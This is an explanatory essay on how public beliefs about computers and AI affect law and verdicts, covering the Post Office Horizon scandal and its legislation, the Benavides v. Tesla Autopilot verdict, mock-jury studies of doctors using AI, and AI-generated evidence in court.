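ITV showed the four episodes from 1 to 4 January 2024. Each drew between 12.9 and 13.6 million viewers, or roughly one in five people in the country. More than 1.2 million people signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, of an honour, and on 9 January she said she would give it back. The next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the convicted sub-postmasters and said some of those affected would receive an upfront payment of £75,000.

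Parliament passed two laws in the following months, and the drama contributed more to the second. Ministers had introduced the first, which authorised compensation payments, before the broadcast, and it received royal assent on 25 January. The second, the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, became law on 24 May. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences connected with post office work at branches that were using Horizon at the time. Scotland passed its own version in June.

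The Act was unusual because Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions by category, without a judge re-examining each case. It may therefore have cleared a few people who had stolen money. But the alternative was to leave many innocent people with criminal records for years, and some had already died waiting.

### What the drama added

The timing is strong evidence that the drama affected the decision to pass the second Act. For four years after the High Court ruling, ministers had left convicted people to appeal one by one. They abandoned that approach six days after the final episode. The public inquiry and the coming general election also put pressure on the government, but neither source of pressure was new that week. ITV broadcast a documentary about the affair straight after the final episode, and newspapers and other broadcasters covered the story heavily, so the effect came from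 the drama, the documentary and the news coverage together. Most of that coverage would probably not have appeared without the drama.

Toby Jones, who played Bates, told a BBC radio station that earlier dramas had influenced politics, "but not quite as urgently and directly as this". He thought it extraordinary that Parliament was discussing the drama within three weeks. Members of Parliament had been discussing the scandal itself for much longer, and two of them are characters in the series. James Arbuthnot had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, and Nadhim Zahawi, who plays himself, had been a member of the committee that questioned the Post Office.

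When Levitt addressed the Lords in March 2026, she thanked Arbuthnot, by then a lord, and Lord Beamish, both long-standing campaigners, and said "It is thanks to them that we are here". She did not mention the drama. Her speech is weak evidence about the drama's effect in 2024, since she was speaking two years later about a different reform, and politicians tend to thank colleagues who are in the room. But the campaigners did supply the facts and court judgments the drama relied on.

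The drama probably changed what many viewers believed about computer errors. In its best-known scene, Hamilton watches her shortfall grow on the screen while on the phone to the Horizon helpline. A viewer who had assumed that computers don't make accounting errors would learn that they can. Nobody seems to have surveyed viewers about this before and after the broadcast, so the size of the change is unknown. Some viewers may even have concluded that computer evidence is generally worthless, which would also be wrong.

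Legislators who had not followed the affair may have learned the same thing from the drama. For the ministers who made the decision, it mainly raised the political risk of delay. The drama therefore affected policy mostly through the public, as the Royal Society's report said was possible, but in this case it probably made the public's beliefs more accurate.

Legislators have been much slower to help people with similar cases that fell outside the Act, which suggests that the drama did not influence them mainly by teaching them that software can be wrong.

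| Group | Does the 2024 Act apply? | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon users prosecuted by the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service | Yes | The Act quashed their convictions |
| Horizon users whose cases the Court of Appeal had already considered | No | They need another route to clear their names |
| Users of Capture, an earlier Post Office system | No | The first case was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026 |
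| Sub-postmasters prosecuted by the benefits department | No | Reviews were still pending in July 2026 |

Capture, which ran on floppy disks, also had faulty programming, according to Beamish's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). He said there were fewer than 30 cases. The government had agreed to pay compensation, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, and he accused it of still arguing "that the computer cannot be wrong". The benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Those cases concerned benefit fraud and may have rested on other evidence, so they are a less exact comparison than the Capture cases.

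### What happened to the presumption

The Act quashed past convictions but did not change the rule of evidence that had helped produce them. Specialists called for a review of that rule in the month of the broadcast. The Law Society of Ireland's *Call for review ‘computer-is-always-right’ law* quotes one of them, who described another criminal trial that collapsed when a database problem turned out to have caused the discrepancies.

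The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence a year later, from January to April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and to leave out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The line is hard to draw. The ministry classed breathalyser readouts as recorded material, although a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor.

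In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, as Parallel Parliament records, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Levitt replied that about 90% of criminal cases involve some computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial. She feared that defence lawyers would make prosecutors prove the reliability of every device. In a rape case that relied on social media messages, for example, British police could not compel a foreign company to certify its system.

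Her concern is reasonable, but the amendment would not have required prosecutors to prove in every case that the computer worked. Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules on digital evidence and that their criminal courts still function. Levitt accepted that the international comparisons needed more work. Another supporter, Baroness Kidron, argued that presuming computers are reliable makes even less sense when AI systems invent information and people can fake recordings. American judges have been considering a separate federal rule on machine-generated evidence (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

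Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after Levitt promised to ask instead for new court rules requiring prosecutors to disclose more when computer-generated evidence could decide an issue in the case. Such rules would address the sub-postmasters' main difficulty if prosecutors complied. On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers involved (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not change the rules on hearsay, which were the subject of the draft. The presumption was still in force nearly two and a half years after the broadcast.

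Public pressure led to quick action on the convictions because people broadly agreed on what had gone wrong and who had suffered. It has done less to change the presumption that computers work correctly, because even experts who want reform disagree about how to define computer evidence. A drama can prompt a minister to act, but it can't settle that disagreement. Levitt thought the word "Horizon" was enough, for now, to remind lawyers that computers fail, but added that "memories are short".

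### A true story about existing software

The case is an imperfect guide to fiction about AI. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* dramatised real events, and its writer could draw on court judgments and years of reporting. Viewers had good reason to believe its central claim. The software already existed and a judge had examined it in detail, which is impossible for an imagined machine in a film about the future.

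The drama's accuracy also came from its sources, not from the medium. An equally moving series about a sub-postmaster who really was a thief could have strengthened the belief that Horizon was right. The public cannot count on broadcasters to correct such beliefs. ITV said it lost about £1 million on the series despite the huge audience, and its head of television partly blamed the subject's lack of appeal abroad.

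## Juries in cases about AI

In recent American lawsuits over AI, jurors have heard experts argue at length about what a system could do, whereas the courts that convicted British sub-postmasters rarely heard how Horizon went wrong. The clearest example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that Tesla must pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

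### Where a belief about AI enters a verdict

A belief about what a machine can do may affect several of the questions that jurors have to answer.

| Question for the jury | Belief that matters |
|---|---|
| Could the maker foresee the misuse? | What the maker should have expected users to believe |
| Did the maker fail to warn? | What a reasonable person would know without a warning, and what this user knew |
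| Was the design defective? | How safely ordinary people expected the product to perform |
| Was a doctor careless? | How far a careful doctor would trust the software |
| How should the jury divide the blame? | Whether the machine or the person could have prevented the harm |

Most of these questions are about what other people believe. Jurors seldom have good evidence of this, so they may rely on their own ideas, including any they picked up from films.

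Overestimating an AI system can hurt either side of a case. A juror who thinks driver-assistance software can avoid any obstacle may conclude that a car that crashed was defective, or that its driver must have interfered. A juror who overrates medical software may blame a doctor for ignoring it.

### The consumer expectations test

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it turns out to be less safe than ordinary consumers expect, as long as the user was doing what the maker intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was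 not reasonably safe without it.

The consumer expectations test makes consumers' beliefs about what a product can do part of the legal standard. Suppose a car brakes automatically for vehicles ahead of it in its lane but not for one parked across the end of the road, and most buyers think it brakes for both. Their mistaken belief helps make the car defective, because the car is less safe than they expect. The maker could solve the problem by improving the brakes or by correcting the belief.

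The definition applies regardless of where the expectation came from, so in principle, a film that convinced the public that cars can brake for anything could make an ordinary car legally defective. A court would probably hesitate to hold a company responsible for somebody else's film. Florida law also limits the test by requiring jurors to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the maker built the product. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) explained this rule as a guard against judging 2019 technology by later standards, a real danger in a trial held six years after the crash.

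Tesla also argued that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to do something no other car could do. This would be true if consumers knew what every car could do, but the test matters most when they don't. Tesla's stronger, underlying complaint is that if any common misconception could make a product defective, manufacturers would be liable for failing to build things nobody could build.

### The crash

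On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered to keep the car in its lane, and its cruise control kept a safe distance from the car in front. The cruise control had a limit of 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

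The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about any of them.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, the system had withdrawn Autopilot 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. After these "strikeouts", he often pulled over, put the car in park and switched Autopilot back on. He was one warning chime away from another strikeout when he crashed.

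### What each side said Autopilot could do

Tesla described Autopilot as an aid for a driver who keeps watching the road. It said that emergency braking systems in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. One of Tesla's experts tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019, and Tesla argued that no car of that year could have avoided the crash.

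Judge Beth Bloom excluded one set of those tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target in daylight at 25 miles per hour, because it was too unlike the crash. She allowed night-time tests at about 60 miles per hour, but planned to tell jurors that the test cars had their driver-assistance systems switched off. The jury had to decide whether McGee's own system was fully on.

The claimants (Benavides Leon's family and Angulo) argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways:

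- Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, although the owner's manual told them not to.
- It did too little to make sure that drivers were paying attention.
- It detected the obstacles and did nothing about them.

Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the crash would have been prevented or much less severe if the car had sounded an alarm or braked automatically when it first detected the obstacles.

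The third argument depends on the difference between detecting a car and being able to brake for it. A person who notices a parked car can normally brake in response, so a juror might assume that a car that had detected the Tahoe could have stopped. Tesla said the software that recognised the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", collecting data for future features, and had no control over the brakes.

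Jurors could accept the other two arguments without thinking highly of Autopilot. Those arguments are strongest if the system was limited and drivers believed otherwise. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) treats them as the major theories in the case and infers that the jury agreed with them. The verdict is therefore poor evidence that the jurors themselves overestimated AI, because they may have decided only that Tesla should have foreseen that its customers would overestimate it.

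Tesla replied that more than 70 car models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to certain roads. The claimants could answer that the Cadillac proved such a restriction was possible. But Tesla's point has some force under the consumer expectations test, because few buyers can have expected a restriction that almost no car had.

### The verdict, and what ten points of blame are worth

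The jury deliberated for about seven hours. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, jurors put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, or $129 million in all. Tesla's part of these compensatory damages, which make up for harm, is

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

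The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. The total of $242.57 million matches the $243 million and 33% in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). (One heading in Tesla's motion gives $42.3 million for the compensatory part, slightly less than these figures imply.)

Each ten-point change in Tesla's share of the blame therefore changes its compensatory damages by $12.9 million. That is only about 5% of the total, but it could matter more on appeal. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages left after the reduction for fault. If the court agrees, a ten-point change would also move the cap by $38.7 million.

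| Tesla's share of blame | Compensatory damages | Total with $200 million punitive | Total if the cap applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | $29.7 million | $229.7 million | $118.7 million |
| 33% (the verdict) | $42.6 million | $242.6 million | $170.3 million |
| 43% | $55.5 million | $255.5 million | $221.9 million |

With the cap, a belief that led jurors to shift ten percentage points of blame would change the damages by $51.6 million, four times as much as without the cap.

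Jurors' beliefs about Autopilot may have had less to do with the punitive award. To award punitive damages, they had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Mary Cummings, an AI safety expert who testified for the claimants, told a Bloomberg podcast four days after the verdict that she thought the jury was punishing Tesla for covering up crash data. She could only guess at the jurors' reasons, but Tesla also blames the size of the award on evidence about the data, as well as evidence about other crashes and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla says the judge had already found that it did not withhold or destroy data in bad faith.

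In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief of 9 July from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. They must mean Tesla's share, because three times the full $129 million would exceed what the jury awarded. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing a company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla's appeal, still listed the case as pending.

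### Films, the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing

McGee's testimony is unusually useful because he described both his beliefs about Autopilot and where they came from. He knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs and that he was responsible for it. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes", and he expected it to stop for a parked car. He said he got these ideas from information on the car and probably from videos online or on Tesla's website, one of which showed people driving without their hands on the wheel. He did not mention films or television series.

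His account may not be reliable, since he gave it after a fatal crash, when he had reason to blame the car. On the night of the crash he told police he had been using "cruise control", which suggests he expected less of the system, though it may just have been the quickest way to describe it. He repeated his later account in 2025, saying "I trusted the technology too much", according to Fast Company.

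Besides McGee's word, the case against the product's name has support from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. The agency concluded that "Autopilot" may lead drivers to think the automation can do more than it can, and noted that other companies generally use more cautious words, such as "assist". But Cummings, who also thought the name was confusing, conceded that she had no study or data to support that opinion.

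In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom's order describes this as a significant number of consumers, though a carmaker could fairly point out that 93% did not make that mistake. McGee would presumably have been among the 93%, because he knew the car couldn't drive itself. He was mistaken about whether it would brake for a parked car while he wasn't looking, which the survey question didn't measure.

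Tesla claimed much more for its cars in its publicity than in its manual. A commercial from before McGee bought the car stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Its makers had staged parts of it, and one Tesla crashed during filming. In 2016 Musk said that the radar would let the car brake for any large, dense object, even "an alien spaceship". Tesla says that the claimants relied on Musk's statements about future technology, and Hanson Bridgett reports that the court criticised the claimants' lawyers for taking some of his words out of context. But his remark about the radar described how the braking system was supposed to work at the time.

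There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk. Bloom explained why the failure-to-warn claim against Tesla could still proceed. A company need not warn of an obvious danger, but a danger is obvious only if a reasonable person would recognise it, whatever this particular driver knew. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was whether everyone knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that to the jury because of what Tesla had told the public.

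Marketing could therefore affect the verdict by influencing the public, even if it never reached the driver. A widely seen film could do the same in theory. The claimants had little reason to look for such a film, since they could show the jury a misleading commercial made by the defendant.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) takes the opposite view of what the public knew, arguing that it was "well known" in 2019 that drivers had to supervise such systems. It cites a 2018 article on the technology website CNET that explained the levels of automation. The article is weak evidence of what ordinary consumers knew. People who read such explainers are more interested in cars than most, and editors commission them because many readers don't yet understand the subject.

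Marketing alone can't explain the verdicts either. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, although the product's name and the company's chief executive were the same as in *Benavides*. The victims in *Benavides*, however, were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on the system.

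### Doctors who disagree with AI

Researchers have tested questions similar to those in *Benavides* with mock jurors and invented malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the doctor's choice harmed the patient.

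Legal scholars had warned that doctors would be more likely to lose a lawsuit if they followed unusual advice from AI. When the AI recommended standard treatment, study participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when it recommended unusual treatment, participants did not judge doctors more leniently for rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment than for accepting it. Participants seem to have given weight to the AI's opinion as well as to ordinary medical practice.

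That may be reasonable, since a doctor should have a good reason to overrule an AI system that is often right. The experiment can't show whether participants trusted the AI too much, because the stories had no benchmark for how much trust it deserved.

A later experiment came closer to testing this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 participants the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Some versions involved no AI. In others, the AI either found the abnormality or also missed it. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found it. In one such version, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. Bernstein points out that a radiologist might be better off in court with no AI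 than with an AI that found the abnormality.

The researchers also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this weakened the tendency to judge radiologists more harshly when the AI had disagreed with them.

To see why the error rate matters, suppose an AI reads 1,000 brain scans, 20 of which contain a bleed. It flags 18 of those 20, but also flags 49 of the 980 healthy scans.

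| | AI flags a bleed | AI finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 18 | 2 |
| No bleed | 49 | 931 |

The AI catches 90% of bleeds and clears 95% of healthy scans, but only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right nearly three-quarters of the time, although that would be a terrible policy. A juror who learns only that the AI spotted this patient's bleed knows about one of the 18 correct flags and none of the 49 false alarms.

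Of the mock jury experiments on AI described here, this one gives the best evidence that beliefs about AI's abilities can affect a verdict. If participants had already assumed that the AI made many mistakes, learning its error rates should have changed their verdicts little. The result also suggests that a short factual statement can correct such beliefs. But participants might have reacted the same way to any number that made the AI look fallible, without working out what it implied.

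Jurors' opinion of the AI is only part of the explanation. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had examined the scan once or twice before reaching the same wrong conclusion. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one look, compared with 53% after two. The margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points if the groups were equal in size. The second look did not help the patient, so participants were apparently giving the radiologist credit for effort. Penn State quotes Bernstein as saying that perceptions of AI and of human liability are changing quickly along with the technology, so these figures may soon be out of date.

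Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied the question in legal systems where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability. Medical experts know more about medical AI than the public does, so if they also favour doctors who follow the AI, popular misconceptions can't be the whole reason that jurors do.

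### Blame after automated-vehicle crashes

Experiments on car crashes suggest that people do not automatically blame the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a human and a car shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, and when both did, they blamed the human more.

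The Miami jury also divided the blame this way, assigning two-thirds to McGee. The comparison is loose, because participants in the experiment read short descriptions and knew who had made which mistake. In a trial, lawyers argue over whether the car made a mistake at all, and beliefs about its abilities matter most in that dispute.

These experiments on doctors and drivers varied what the AI did, what the person did and what participants learned about the AI. Because they did not vary what participants had watched, they can't show whether films or television affected anyone's verdict.

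### AI output as evidence

In some trials, AI is the source of the evidence rather than the subject of the dispute. American federal courts require expert witnesses to use reliable methods, but a party may try to present a program's output without calling an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for public comment a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The rule had not taken effect by December 2026. It would require the party relying on the machine to show that its output is reliable, whereas English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly.

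Under the proposal, a judge would decide whether the output was reliable enough before the jury saw it. This could keep out a bad program, but jurors would still have to decide how much weight to give a good one. In the radiology experiments, the AI's finding served as evidence that a careful doctor would have seen the abnormality, and mock jurors gave that evidence less weight once they knew how often the AI was wrong. Courts might therefore do well to require an error rate, measured on the same kind of task, whenever they admit such output.

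In 2024, a judge in the Washington state murder case *State v. Puloka* refused to let the jury see a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI. Forensic video specialists had not accepted the method, and it was unclear how the software had filled in the missing detail. Investigators in television crime dramas often sharpen a blurred picture into a clear one. A juror who believed those scenes might assume that detail added by the software had been recovered from the original recording.

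The opposite mistake is to doubt a genuine recording because AI could have made it. In a 2023 lawsuit over an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that Musk had made certain recorded statements about the system, saying he was a frequent target of deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). The judge objected that any famous person could disown their public statements this way. Tesla settled the case in 2024, so no jury considered the argument.

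Jurors are right to believe that AI can produce convincing fakes, but that possibility is not evidence that a particular recording is fake. They can judge a recording by considering where it came from, who has had it since and whether other evidence agrees with it.

### What a court can correct

Lawyers could use voir dire to find out what prospective jurors think AI can do. To detect mistaken beliefs, they would have to ask about a particular ability, such as whether a 2019 car with driver assistance would brake for a parked vehicle blocking the road. Asking whether someone likes science fiction or fears AI would reveal little, because the surveys found only weak links between viewing and opinions of AI. Published rulings seldom include voir dire questions unless someone appeals over them, as happened in Maryland with questions about *CSI*.

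Voir dire can remove a person with a false belief, but it doesn't correct the belief. In a case that depends on what consumers expect, removing such people could also bias the jury. Suppose 40% of the public wrongly expect a car to brake for a parked vehicle, and Tesla's lawyers remove everyone who admits to expecting it. The remaining jurors might conclude from one another's views that no ordinary consumer expects it. The claimants could create the opposite bias by removing sceptics. A judge would do better to allow the removal only of jurors who can't set aside their own expectations.

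Expert testimony can correct beliefs about what a system does. In *Benavides* the jurors heard about tests of comparable cars and what the car had detected, which is more than most people know about their own vehicles. Cummings, a professor used to noticing when students stop listening, thought the jurors followed the technical evidence. Cross-examination also exposed gaps in her side's case. Moore, for example, conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

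Experts are less helpful on what ordinary people expect, because an engineer has no special knowledge of that. A good survey would be better evidence than either side's intuition. It would describe the situation in the case, ask people what they think the car would do, and sample the public in the right country and, ideally, the right year. By the time of a trial, though, news coverage of the crash may have changed people's minds, making it too late to find out what they expected when the car was sold.

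A judge's instructions can direct jurors to the right date and the right legal question. Florida's rule on the state of technical knowledge does this, as does telling jurors that test cars had their driver assistance switched off. Instructions are less suitable for correcting jurors' beliefs about what a system can do when the two sides dispute it. If Judge Bloom had told the jury what Autopilot could do, she would have decided part of the case for them.

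Researchers should also check whether such instructions influence jurors, since those meant to reduce mock jurors' demand for forensic evidence had no effect. The radiology result is more promising, perhaps because participants received a specific fact to use instead of instructions on how to think. A court could do the same by having both sides agree on a short statement of how often the system succeeds and fails at the relevant task, as of the relevant date. If they can't agree, as Tesla and the claimants couldn't on whether the car should have braked, the jury still has to choose between the experts.
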